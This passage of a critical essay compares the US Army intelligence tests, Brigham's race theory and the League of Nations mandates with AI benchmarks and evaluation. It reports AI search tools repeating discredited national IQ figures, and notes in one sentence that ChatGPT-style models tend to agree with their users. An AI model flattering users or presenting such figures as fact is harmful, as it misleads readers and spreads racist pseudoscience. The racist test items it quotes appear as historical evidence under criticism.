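Most men who had grown up in an American town would have found these questions easy, but a farm labourer who had arrived from Sicily a few years earlier would have had to guess. Gould tells of a Sicilian recruit who added a crucifix to a drawing of a house without a chimney, because houses at home had one, and the examiner marked him wrong. One question on the Alpha test, which Black recruits also took, used a slur to ask how many legs an African has and offered 2, 4, 6 or 8 as answers.

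The testing conditions made these problems worse. Beta had men write with a pencil against the clock, though some had never held one. The rules required men who failed Alpha to take Beta, and men who failed Beta to take an individual examination, but busy camps often skipped these steps and gave Alpha to men who could barely read. On several parts of the tests, zero was one of the most common scores. A zero on a part that begins with very easy questions usually means that the man did not understand what he was supposed to do.

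### Nations and races in order

Yerkes published the results in 1921 as *Psychological Examining in the United States Army*. His assistant Edwin Boring converted the scores from about 160,000 of the records into mental ages. A man's mental age is the age at which the average child does as well as he did. White recruits averaged about 13. Men born in Russia averaged 11.3, men born in Italy 11.0, men born in Poland 10.7 and Black recruits 10.4.

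Newspapers took the first figure to mean that the typical American man had the mind of a 13-year-old. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out in the *New Republic* in 1922 that the average adult cannot have less than average adult intelligence. The error was in the human baseline, which Lewis Terman of Stanford University had set at a mental age of 16 after testing a small group of Californians. The army's far larger sample should have led psychologists to revise it.

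In a handbook of 1920, Yerkes and his colleague Clarence Yoakum had written that the tests measured "native intellectual ability" and that schooling and surroundings affected a man's grade only a little. The army's own data fit this claim badly, since scores correlated strongly with years of schooling (about 0.75). Yerkes answered that bright children stay in school longer, but this can hardly explain the scores of men from southern counties that had few schools for Black children. Black recruits from some northern states also outscored white recruits from some southern ones. Defenders of the tests supposed that the ablest Black families had moved north, but in the 1930s Klineberg found that children who left the South had done no better at school there than those who stayed, and that the migrants' test scores rose with the years they spent in New York.

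Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, turned the army data into a theory of race in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He sorted Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races, a scheme that Madison Grant, who had defended the display of Ota Benga in the Bronx, had popularised. Nobody had recorded which of these races a recruit belonged to, so Brigham guessed what share of each country's population belonged to each race and divided the country's scores in the same proportions. He ranked Nordics first and Black Americans below all three European races.

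One table should have made Brigham doubt his conclusions. Immigrants who had lived in the United States for up to five years had an average mental age of 11.3, and the average rose steadily with time in the country, to 13.7 for those who had been there more than twenty years. The obvious explanation is that they had learned English and become familiar with American products such as Crisco. Brigham instead concluded that each new wave of immigrants was less intelligent than the one before. He also thought the low scores of Jewish soldiers tended to disprove the popular belief that Jews were highly intelligent. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* recounts that Jewish Americans scored above average by the Second World War, a change too quick for heredity to explain.

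Brigham withdrew his conclusions in a 1930 article in the *Psychological Review*. He argued that examiners should not compare groups with a test in English unless the groups had had equal chances to learn English. He also argued that the parts of the army tests did not all measure the same thing, so examiners should not have added up their scores. He called his own book one of the most pretentious of the racial comparisons and declared it "without foundation". Congress had passed the immigration law that the book had seemed to support six years before the article appeared.

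### The tests and the immigration law of 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 capped yearly immigration from each European country at 2 per cent of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1890. Congress picked 1890 because most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived later, so their quotas would be tiny. Gould argued that the army data gave eugenicists their most powerful weapon in the campaign for these quotas. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein replied in *American Psychologist* in 1983 that Congress had taken almost no notice of intelligence tests. They found hardly any discussion of the tests in the hearings and floor debates, and the act does not mention them. They added that most testers had not seen their results as a case for such quotas.

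Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Gould was the best-known critic of intelligence testing and Herrnstein one of its best-known defenders. Their positions were closer than the quarrel suggests. Gould accepted that Congress would have restricted immigration without scientists' help, and claimed only that eugenicists had shaped the timing and form of the act. Congress had already passed a first quota law in May 1921, two years before Brigham's book. The tests probably gave restrictionists a respectable argument for something they already wanted, which is a smaller role than many later accounts give the tests.

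### What intelligence tests and benchmarks have in common

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare the US Army intelligence tests with AI benchmarks. They point out that both set standard tasks, score performance in numbers, and often combine the numbers into a ranking. They argue that anyone who does this has to make ethical choices, some of which look purely technical. They do not claim that machines think like people or that benchmarks are racist.

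Their argument starts from the word "intelligence", which philosophers would call a thick concept, meaning one that describes something and judges it at the same time. Calling a woman open-minded describes how she handles new evidence and also praises her for it. "Healthy" and "intelligent" work the same way. If "intelligent" contains praise, then deciding which abilities count as intelligence means deciding which abilities deserve praise, and people will disagree about that, even within the same culture.

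Some psychologists think they can avoid the disagreement with statistics. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he estimated a hidden common factor, g, from this pattern. The definition of g does not refer to praise. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study families of tasks, such as working memory, and single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits, but they disagree about how many families there are and where each one ends. Some worry that g itself changes with the set of tests used to estimate it, and somebody still has to choose those tests.

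Boring, who had processed the army data for Yerkes, proposed in 1923 that intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which applies the idea of thick concepts to general AI, uses his remark to show how a definition can become circular. Researchers reduce the ordinary meaning of intelligence to the part their tests can measure, but keep using the prestigious word.

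Benchmark designers must also choose which tasks to include. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, averaged a model's results on eight language tasks into one number, which its designers presented as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding in English. Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that the tasks seemed to have been chosen because they were easily available, and that no benchmark can measure general ability. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer the approach of HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University. HELM's designers chose tasks that people might want a model to do, included the detection of toxic language, reported several measures besides accuracy, and listed what they had left out. Readers can therefore see what the designers valued, although HELM is no more neutral than SuperGLUE.

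The choice of what counts as validity also involves values. To check whether a test measures what it should, psychologists can see whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing, whether it predicts later results, or whether people who do well on it also do well outside the laboratory. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict school marks, jobs and health. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept this but observe that psychologists check against those outcomes because people care about them. They add that the evidence should be stronger where a mistake would do more harm, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk.

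Yerkes compared scores on the army's Alpha test with officers' opinions of their men and found reasonable agreement. This is some evidence that Alpha could help the US Army pick sergeants quickly, but not that it measured the inborn ability of Italians. That claim would need a different kind of check, and a much stricter one given what depended on it.

Researchers commonly test a machine learning model on examples held back from the same collection as its training data. A good score then shows only that the model has learned that collection. Anyone who wants to know whether it will work in other settings has to specify those settings. For example, the designers of a benchmark for offensive language have to decide whether to take labels from one country or several, and whether a model that does well only in American English is good enough.

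Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also argue that a test can help cause the results it predicts, which they call path dependence. If a school puts low-scoring pupils in a class with worse teaching, they will probably do worse on the next test, and the first test will seem to have predicted it. In AI, researchers put money and time into the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks. Nearly all the tasks in GLUE, the benchmark before SuperGLUE, required a model to compare sequences of text, which suited the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason with explicit probabilities, would do with the same investment.

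As a modest remedy, they ask designers to write down the values behind a benchmark and conference reviewers to check that the designers have done so. They also see a role for neutrality, and argue that once researchers have settled what to measure and why, they should judge the results only by whether they are true.

### Scoring a machine instead of a recruit

Much of this argument would apply to any test. A driving examiner also decides what counts as good driving, and "good driving" mixes description and evaluation as much as "intelligence" does, yet nobody thinks driving tests rank peoples. The argument shows that somebody's values set the standard. To show that a benchmark is a new scale of civilisation, one would also have to show that those values belong to one population and that others are disadvantaged as a result.

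The army psychologists tested knowledge of English and of American life but reported the results as inborn intelligence. The SuperGLUE paper, by contrast, specifies that its benchmark tests understanding of English. This matters because a reader who knows that a test covers English is less likely to mistake a low score for a lack of intelligence.

The other obvious difficulty with the comparison is that a benchmark scores a machine. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note in a footnote that intelligence researchers, unlike benchmark designers, want to know how far heredity and environment cause differences in scores. This difference deserves more than a footnote. Yerkes's ranking was dangerous because he claimed that the differences in scores were inborn, and a benchmark score doesn't imply that anyone's abilities are inborn.

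Path dependence also has different consequences in the two cases. A pupil placed in the worse class loses out on education. If researchers neglect Bayesian models, science may miss a good idea, but the models are not harmed.

One of their examples does survive the objection. Some image benchmarks require a model to label photographs of people as men or women. Developers train models to match the labels, and businesses then use the models on the public. People whom the software misclassifies may start to dress or present themselves so that it classifies them correctly, and developers will later train new models on photographs of them. The parallel with the army tests is strongest in cases like this, where the benchmark scores a model but a company then uses its categories to sort people.

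### Neutral encoding

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly led a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, makes a broader claim in *Neutral Encoding*. She defines neutral encoding as the process by which "social hierarchies are laundered into scientific measurement systems". People stop seeing the hierarchy because it is now expressed as numbers. Yerkes's tests are one of her examples, though she repeats the view that they were used to restrict immigration and doesn't mention that this is disputed. Her main example comes from medicine.

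Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that they are failing. In 1999 researchers introduced a formula that adjusted for race. Studies had found that Black Americans had more creatinine than other Americans with equally healthy kidneys, and the researchers assumed, but did not establish, that the reason was greater muscle mass. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 16 per cent.

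Suppose a hospital puts patients on the transplant list once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient and a Black patient have the same blood test result, which gives an estimate of 18. The white patient goes on the list. The formula multiplies the Black patient's 18 by 1.16 to get about 21, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse. Chowdhury reports that the adjustment worked poorly for Black people in Europe and Africa, which suggests it reflected conditions in the United States and not a trait of Black people everywhere. A task force of American kidney specialists dropped race from the formula in 2021.

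The kidney formula with a race term is a good example of a measurement that harmed the people it claimed to describe accurately, without anyone having to intend the harm. But it differs from the scale of civilisation in some ways that weaken the general claim. The formula gave Black patients the higher score, and the damage came from the cut-off that hospitals applied to it. Any doctor could also see the race term in the formula. Researchers can measure kidney function directly by slower methods, so they could check the estimate and find the error. No such method exists for inborn intelligence, so Yerkes could not check his tests this way.

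Chowdhury's main AI example is Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI trained in 2021 to judge whether actions are right or wrong. Its training data included 1.7 million moral judgments, largely from English-speaking workers in the United States. Delphi judged it acceptable to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to say the same to a Muslim, and it presented these verdicts as common sense. Its developers had acknowledged that their data mainly reflected English-speaking American culture, so this limitation was public, as the race term in the kidney formula had been.

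Delphi was a model, and a biased model is a different problem from a biased benchmark. Chowdhury connects the two by arguing that the same sort of workers also supply the judgments in many safety tests and the feedback that companies use to train models. If so, a model could pass a test because both have the same blind spots. That is plausible, and researchers can check it by comparing the answers of markers from different countries, but Chowdhury's essay does not report such a comparison. She proposes a larger community of independent evaluators who design tests for the people they know, which would at least reveal the disagreements.

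### A definition from 1994

These arguments concern similarities between intelligence testing and AI evaluation, but in one case AI researchers borrowed directly from intelligence testing. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a 154-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and called it an early form of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate over this claim was much like psychologists' earlier debate over g.

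Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers had signed in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. It described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Other parts of the statement discussed race. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, wrote it in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray that connected race, IQ and social policy. She invited 131 people to sign, and 48 refused.

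The statement put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and of Black Americans at about 85, and it denied that the tests were biased against Black Americans. It was more cautious than Brigham had been. It noted that people of every group are found at every IQ level, and it gave no definite cause for the gap in averages, though it allowed that genes might play a part.

Two weeks after the paper by Bubeck and colleagues appeared, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna traced the source of its definition in their podcast episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). They had hoped that psychologists wrote the statement to rebut *The Bell Curve*, but found that it was written to defend the book. Bubeck and colleagues apparently used the definition without considering that purpose. In a later episode, Hanna and Bender (2025) recalled that the reference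 stayed in the paper until Bender complained about it online. They also noted that the psychologist John Carroll, another signatory, was one of the three people after whom psychologists named the theory of abilities behind a 2025 definition of general AI.

Hanna and Bender go too far when they conclude that any attempt to put intelligence on a single scale is a eugenic project, whoever makes it. Eugenicists wanted to decide who should have children, and a person can believe in g, or give a computer a score out of 100, without wanting that. A bad source also does not make a definition false. Bubeck and colleagues did not compare races, and their claims about GPT-4 would be the same if they had taken the list of abilities from a dictionary.

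Bender's stronger objection is that a good mark on a human test could not by itself show that GPT-4 had the ability the test measures in people. A bar examination is meant to find out whether a person knows enough to practise law, and examiners can check the results against the careers of the people who pass. Nobody had done such a check for GPT-4 in 2023. Yerkes made a similar mistake when he took a test that might suit literate Americans and interpreted the scores in the same way for men on whom nobody had checked it. In both cases, the remedy is to compare the scores with what the person or machine can do in practice.

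### National IQ figures in AI answers

The old rankings reached the public more directly through AI search tools. In 2002 the British psychologist Richard Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published average IQs for 185 countries. They had test results for only 81 and estimated the other 104 from neighbouring countries. Lynn kept revising the figures until his death in 2023, and critics kept finding samples that could not represent a nation. Angola's figure came from 19 people, and Eritrea's came from children in orphanages.

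In October 2024 *Wired* reported that Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, had searched Google for national IQ figures. Google's AI Overview, a summary that an AI model writes above the search results, gave Pakistan an IQ of 80. Similar searches returned 45.07 for Sierra Leone and 75.2 for Kenya. Hermansson recognised the numbers as Lynn's. *Wired* found that Microsoft's Copilot and the search tool Perplexity also repeated figures of this kind.

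An IQ of 45 would mean that the average adult in Sierra Leone had a severe intellectual disability. Anyone who stopped to think would see that the number must be wrong, but its two decimal places make it look more reliable than it is. The doubt about machines and people does not apply here, because the score was for the people of Sierra Leone. The reader was not told who produced it or how.

Google told *Wired* that the answers broke its policies and that it had removed them, although ordinary search results continued to show some of Lynn's figures. Scientific American quotes another part of the company's reply, which said that for some searches "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". This is a fair description, because scientists who think that a national IQ is meaningless do not publish rival numbers, so a tool that looks for a number will mostly find Lynn's. The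 designers can avoid this only if the tool can answer that no good figure exists.

A later exchange gives a slight hint of how AI tools have changed. Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal “Intelligence”* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked, supported retracting a 2010 paper in which Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg argued that national IQs must be valid because they correlate with skin colour. But the person asking was already a critic of the paper, and language models tend to agree with their users. Judging a paper is also easier than responding to a request for Sierra Leone's IQ, where nothing in the prompt signals that the question has no good answer. It would be useful to repeat Hermansson's searches on all the main tools, in several wordings, and record which still give a number.

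Meanwhile, some scientists are trying to end the use of the database. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, has been writing to journals that published papers based on it. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, she says the figures have no scientific merit at all. Her campaign had led to two retractions by the time the article was published. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) describes the withdrawal of a 2010 study from *Proceedings B*, a Royal Society journal. The study, led by Christopher Eppig, argued that infectious disease best explained why some countries had low average IQs. Eppig attributed the differences to environment rather than heredity, but the data were just as bad for that purpose.

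The publisher Elsevier hosts more than 100 of Lynn's papers, including several versions of the database. In December 2024, Devlin and Pegg reported in *IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction* that the company was reviewing its decision to publish them.

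## The League of Nations mandates: ranking peoples without claiming inborn difference

Lynn, like Brigham before him, believed that heredity explained much of a nation's low score. People who publish AI benchmark scores almost never think of them that way, because they expect the next model to do better. If the old rankings were dangerous because they claimed inborn difference, the comparison should not apply to benchmarks. The mandate system of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up to keep the peace, offers a way to test this. Between 1920 and 1946, the League graded whole peoples by their development and officially expected them to advance.

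### Sorting territories into classes

At the peace conference of 1919 the victors had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. Their armies already occupied both, and some governments wanted to annex what they held. Woodrow Wilson, the American president, opposed annexation and took up a plan by Jan Smuts, a South African general and politician, under which a state would govern a territory on behalf of the League of Nations and answer to it. Smuts had meant the plan for Eastern Europe and the Near East, and Wilson extended it to the German colonies. According to the League's own history, *The Mandates System* (1945), Smuts had left them out because he thought the "barbarians" who lived there could not possibly govern themselves.

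In Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, the drafters wrote of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation", and placed them under the guardianship of "advanced nations". They called each guardian a mandatory and its commission a mandate. A mandatory's powers were to depend on the people's stage of development, geography and economic conditions. Like Tylor and Morgan, who believed every people could advance, the drafters treated a low rank as temporary.

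| Class | Territories and mandatories | What the mandatory could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan (Britain); Syria and Lebanon (France) | Advise and assist a nation whose independence the League provisionally recognised |
| B | Tanganyika (Britain); Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium); Cameroons and Togoland (each split between Britain and France) | Govern directly, but suppress the slave trade, protect native land rights and give all League members equal trading rights |
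| C | South West Africa (South Africa); New Guinea (Australia); Western Samoa (New Zealand); Nauru (Britain, Australia and New Zealand); islands north of the equator (Japan) | Govern under its own laws, as if the territory were part of its own country, with some protections for the inhabitants |

Even a country holding a class A mandate could do much more than advise. Britain had full powers to legislate and administer in Palestine, and France controlled Syria's foreign relations.

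The classes were also a poor guide to development. Article 22 justified class C by a territory's small or sparse population, its closeness to the mandatory power, or its distance "from the centres of civilisation", none of which shows whether people can run a government. Nobody tested the inhabitants before assigning a territory to a class. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had wanted to keep the territories they had conquered, and class C nearly allowed this. The League had no procedure for moving a territory from C to B or from B to A, and no territory ever moved.

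Article 22 required that the wishes of the class A communities be a principal consideration in choosing their mandatory power. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and reported that most of the petitions it received opposed French rule. The Allied powers gave France the mandate for Syria at San Remo in April 1920.

### A rubric for independence

For its first ten years the League had no rule for when a mandatory power's guardianship of a territory should end. Then Britain proposed that Iraq join the League in 1932. In January 1930 the Council, the League's executive body, asked the Permanent Mandates Commission what general conditions a territory must meet before its mandate could end. The Commission was a panel of experts who read the mandatory powers' annual reports. No member came from a mandated territory. Ten of the eleven members who attended its June 1931 session were European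 and the other was Japanese. Its members included Lord Lugard, who had governed Nigeria for Britain, and Martial Merlin, who had governed French West Africa.

The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record that Merlin proposed five requirements and that Pierre Orts, a Belgian, drafted the final text of the conditions, which followed them closely. The Council adopted the conditions in September, and two months later the Mandates Commission applied them to Iraq.

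| Condition | Finding on Iraq, November 1931 |
|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | Met; Britain had vouched for this, and the Commission knew of nothing to the contrary |
| The ability to defend its territory and independence | Iraq's own forces could not stop an invader, but League membership and a treaty with Britain would make up for that |
| The ability to keep the peace everywhere within its borders | Met, again on Britain's word |
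| Enough revenue for the normal needs of government | Probably met, though the currency and the state's credit were still untested |
| Laws and courts that treat everyone equally | Met, given some improvements and the safeguards in an existing agreement with Britain |

This list was a far better rubric than Morgan's, because it covered things that any state has to do. The Commission also set a sensible pass mark. It agreed with Britain that a new state need not match the most highly developed countries, and it accepted that a small country might rely on allies, as many European ones did.

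No condition on the list required that the inhabitants want independence or have a say in their government. Lugard had suggested that the new government should be acceptable to the majority. Merlin opposed any mention of majorities or minorities because he thought it would lead to insoluble difficulties, and the final conditions mention neither.

The Commission also asked for seven guarantees from any new state. The first was protection for racial, linguistic and religious minorities. Most of the others served outsiders' interests. The new state had to respect the legal privileges of foreigners, let missionaries work, take over the debts that the mandatory had contracted in its name, and keep existing treaties in force until they expired or a party lawfully withdrew. It also had to honour all rights legally acquired under the mandate, including company concessions. Earlier in the same session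 the members had argued about an agreement that let the Iraq Petroleum Company run a pipeline across Palestine for seventy years, and Count de Penha Garcia, the Portuguese member, had concluded that the company got much the better of the bargain. Under these terms, a country able to govern itself would have stayed under guardianship if it objected to such a debt or contract.

### Who did the marking

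M. Van Rees, the Dutch vice-chairman, wrote that the Council, not the inhabitants, should decide whether they could stand by themselves. In Lugard's view, the Council "would never take action except at the request of the Mandatory", and only the mandatory could judge whether its territory was strong enough to stand alone. The state that would lose a territory therefore also decided when to propose it for independence.

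Britain wanted Iraq to be judged ready for independence. Under a 1930 treaty, Britain would keep air bases in Iraq after independence, which would cost much less than governing the country. The Commission admitted that it had never observed Iraq's administration at first hand and had relied mainly on British reports and witnesses, along with petitions on which Britain had commented. It added that it could not have considered ending the mandate if Britain had not accepted moral responsibility for the outcome.

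The members had good reason to hesitate. Courts in Baghdad had taken property from the Bahá'ís, a small religious community, and awarded it to others. The Commission examined the case in 1928, and in 1929 the Council asked Britain to put it right. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, conceded in November 1931 that this was a miscarriage of justice and had still not been corrected. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931) record Orts's conclusion that the Iraqi government was too weak to make the majority respect a minority's rights. Humphrys replied that miscarriages of justice happened in other countries too, and that Britain had questioned only this one Iraqi judgment in eleven years. Later that month the Commission found that Iraq's laws and courts would give uniform justice to all.

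The Assembly voted unanimously on 3 October 1932 to admit Iraq to the League under Article 22 and these conditions, according to an editor's note to *The General Principles Governing the Termination of a Mandate* (1932). Before its admission, Iraq had formally promised to protect minorities. In August 1933, Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen killed hundreds of Assyrians, a Christian minority, in and around the village of Simele. The examination had established that Iraq would sign the promise but had done little to find out whether its army would keep it.

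### Petitions from the people graded

Inhabitants could petition the League only through the mandatory, which added its own comments. In December 1930 the Arab Executive Committee in Palestine asked the League to cancel both the mandate and the Balfour Declaration, Britain's 1917 promise to support a Jewish national home there. It argued that both violated Article 22, and it demanded a government responsible to an elected council. Leopoldo Palacios, the Spanish member who reported on the petition, called the request for cancellation incompatible with the mandate. He acknowledged that some of the arguments had force but thought it unnecessary to examine them separately, since the Commission already discussed Palestine every year.

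In 1930, three men from Aleppo protested against the constitution that France had imposed on Syria and asked for an inquiry. They objected particularly to an article that put French powers above the rest of the constitution. In Damascus, 184 people signed a similar protest. The Commission's Japanese member, Nobumichi Sakenobe, advised that neither protest needed action because the Commission had already discussed the constitution with the French high commissioner. One of the three men from Aleppo, listed as Nazem el Kodzi, was probably Nazim al-Qudsi, a young lawyer who became president of Syria in 1961.

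Western Samoa was in the lowest class, yet its people had organised a movement, the Mau, that boycotted New Zealand's administration across the islands. In December 1929 police fired on a Mau procession in Apia and killed the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi and several others. The Commission received three petitions about New Zealand's rule, one of them from Olaf Nelson, a Samoan merchant whom New Zealand had exiled. It acted on none of them, mainly because New Zealand's courts and officials had already considered the cases. New Zealand's representative called the situation "quite satisfactory". Bringing a colonial government to a standstill took considerable political skill, but the mandate system treated it as disorder.

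Some of the people being assessed wanted a stricter assessment. Christian campaigners feared Iraqi rule without League supervision, and Kurdish petitioners sought a government of their own. The JTA's *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission* quotes Humphrys warning against assuming that the Christian and Yezidi minorities were completely satisfied. The Commission told one campaigner that the League would protect minorities all the more zealously if it was sure of their loyalty to Iraq. Its first recommendation on the eight Kurdish petitions was to thank Britain for investigating them so carefully.

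### The end of the system

No other territory left the mandate system by meeting the conditions set in 1931. Syria and Lebanon became independent during the Second World War and its aftermath, when France was too weak to hold them. At its last meeting, in 1946, the League of Nations Assembly recalled with satisfaction that it had helped Iraq reach "a condition of complete independence". It did not mention that Britain had invaded the country in 1941 to remove a government friendly to Germany. The United Nations took over most of the remaining territories as trusteeships, but South Africa refused to hand over South West Africa, which became independent as Namibia only in 1990.

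By 1960 former colonies had enough votes in the UN General Assembly to reject the idea that a people had to pass a test before becoming independent. That December the Assembly adopted its Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, which states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including five of the seven that had held League mandates.

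The declaration does not deny that countries differ in how well prepared they are. Its supporters objected to using a lack of preparation as a reason for keeping control, because the power that judged a people unprepared had also been in charge of preparing it. The Congo had fewer than thirty university graduates when Belgium left in June 1960. Using this to justify more years of Belgian rule would have rewarded Belgium for failing to educate the Congolese. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe the same path dependence in schools.

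### Fanon's argument

At the First Congress of Negro Writers and Artists in Paris in 1956, Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who worked in French Algeria, explained why racism could survive without a claim of inborn difference. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff builds on his speech in *The Persistent Power of Cultural Racism* (Alcoff, 2023).

Biological racism claims that ancestry determines ability and character. After the Nazi occupations, few people in Western Europe could say this openly, and scientists could show that it was false. Colonial powers still wanted the land and labour of the people they ruled, so they needed another justification for ruling them. Fanon argued that they found it in culture. Racism now targeted "a certain form of existing", meaning a people's religion, dress, family life and ways of working, rather than the individual's body. A government could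 admit that a colonised child had the same brain as a French child and still argue that the child's people were too backward to govern themselves. Fanon therefore thought racism was part of how a colonial country was organised, whatever its citizens privately felt.

Ramón Grosfoguel, a Puerto Rican sociologist, used this argument in a 1999 study of Caribbean migrants to the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Many of these migrants were citizens of the countries they moved to. He described a shift in racial language worldwide after 1945, driven by the defeat of Nazism and the civil rights struggles of the 1960s. People who would no longer call the migrants biologically inferior could still blame their poverty on their habits and values, and so ignore discrimination by employers and landlords.

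Alcoff adds that evidence about individuals does little against this kind of ranking. If one migrant becomes a judge, people who look down on the migrant's culture can say that the judge has escaped it. She also cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who found that men in India and the United States killed their female partners at about the same rate. The killers often used fire in India and guns in the United States, but people tended to explain only the Indian killings by culture. Bruner had applied a similar double standard at St. Louis.

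Biological and cultural rankings of peoples flourished together long before the Nazis discredited the biological kind, so the history is not a simple move from biology to culture. The Council approved the B mandates in July 1922, and Brigham published his ranking of nations by claimed inborn differences the next year. Alcoff acknowledges that Europeans had ranked cultures since the conquest of the Americas, and that Fanon knew this. The change after 1945 was probably in how often people used each argument in public.

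A more serious objection is that the term "cultural racism" could cover any criticism of another society's customs. Alcoff does not want the term to be that broad. She regards criticism as legitimate, and even a sign of respect, when the critic is willing to listen to a reply. Fanon also compared cultures and judged some racist and others not. Calling a cultural ranking racist therefore requires evidence that it sorts people by descent, even though its stated criterion is what they do.

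The League did not apply its conditions for independence equally. In the 1931 debate, William Rappard, the Swiss member, said that the white settlers of South West Africa were clearly able to stand alone and that the Black majority needed guardianship. He proposed no test for the settlers. In 1922 the territory's white-run administration had sent aircraft to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama people who were resisting its taxes, and about a hundred people died. Such a government would have failed the condition on equal justice. The League also did not require the new states of Eastern Europe to meet such conditions before they became members. Poland joined in 1920 while it was fighting over its borders, although it did have to sign a treaty protecting minorities.

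Descent alone, however, did not keep a people out of the League, since Ethiopia, Liberia, Haiti, Siam and Persia were all members. Rappard and Lugard also wanted to stop a white minority from claiming independence and ruling everyone else. South Africa had earlier suggested that South West Africa could soon govern itself because of its settlers, and several members of the Mandates Commission replied that Article 22 referred to the native population. In this case, the idea of guardianship protected native people, at least on paper, even though it belittled them.

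### What a changeable grade is worth

It is still worth assessing how well a government works. Some states have more honest courts than others, people can learn to run a budget or a police force, and the inhabitants suffer when officials cannot do these things. The Assyrians would have benefited from a more searching examination of Iraq. Identifying a fault can also help to correct it. The mandatory powers had to publish annual reports, answer questions in Geneva and limit forced labour, which was more than most colonial governments had to do.

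A grade that can change is also better than a fixed one. People who believe a group is inferior by birth have no reason to build schools for it or ever to reconsider its grade. Under Article 22, the mandatories had at least promised to develop the territories and eventually leave. Unlike Brigham's tables, this gave the ranked peoples something to appeal to, as the Arab Executive Committee did when it accused Britain of breaking the article.

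But the promise had no date, and every decision remained with the states that had made it. Van Rees thought in 1931 that only the class A territories could expect independence in the fairly near future. For someone in Tanganyika or Samoa, being told "not yet" for a whole lifetime had much the same effect as being told "never". Giving up the claim of inborn difference removed the excuse for permanent rule, but the people being graded still had no say in the criteria and no other examiner to go to, and the mandatory power could still gain from their low grade. The mandates are evidence that such grading arrangements can do serious harm without any theory of heredity.

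AI benchmarks do better on the first point, since developers replace their models every few months and a low score rarely lasts. The other points depend on who runs the test and what follows from it. Suppose a company decides, using its own test, that its medical assistant is not yet good enough in Hausa and delays the release in northern Nigeria. The delay may well protect patients, but Hausa-speaking doctors would still want to know what the test contained, whether a Hausa speaker had checked the answers, and what score would be enough. They would have even more reason to ask these questions if the company were eager to announce a pass, as Britain was with Iraq.

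## Kohlberg's stages of moral development as a test for language models

The League of Nations mandates bear on AI only as an analogy, because no benchmark designer took anything from the League. Another ranking has a direct line of descent to a test given to a language model. Around 1900 the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse put ways of moral thinking in an order that ended with Western Europe. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) drew on Hobhouse for his theory of how moral reasoning develops from childhood. The psychologist James Rest turned that theory into a questionnaire, which four Microsoft researchers gave to GPT-4 in 2023. Kohlberg, Rest and the Microsoft researchers each changed what they inherited, so the descent alone does not show that the test still ranks peoples.

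### From Hobhouse to Kohlberg

Spencer thought that conduct evolves along with society, and that warlike societies based on obedience give way to peaceful ones based on free agreement. Hobhouse compared law, marriage and the treatment of strangers across many peoples in *Morals in Evolution* (1906). He traced a movement from blood revenge to public courts, and from duties owed to one's own group to duties owed to every human being. In *Societal complexity and moral development*, the psychologist Carolyn Edwards (1975) counts both men among the writers who saw Western Europe as the summit of moral as well as social evolution.

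Hobhouse was a liberal who had opposed the Boer War, and he attributed moral progress to changes in thought and institutions, not to race. Like Morgan, he placed societies along a single path, with his own furthest ahead.

By the middle of the twentieth century most social scientists had given up such schemes. Anthropologists held that no scientific standard exists for calling one people's values better than another's. Most psychologists thought that children absorb the values around them, so a "more moral" child is one who conforms more closely to its parents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, it was also hard to believe that human nature grows towards goodness with much of the world at war.

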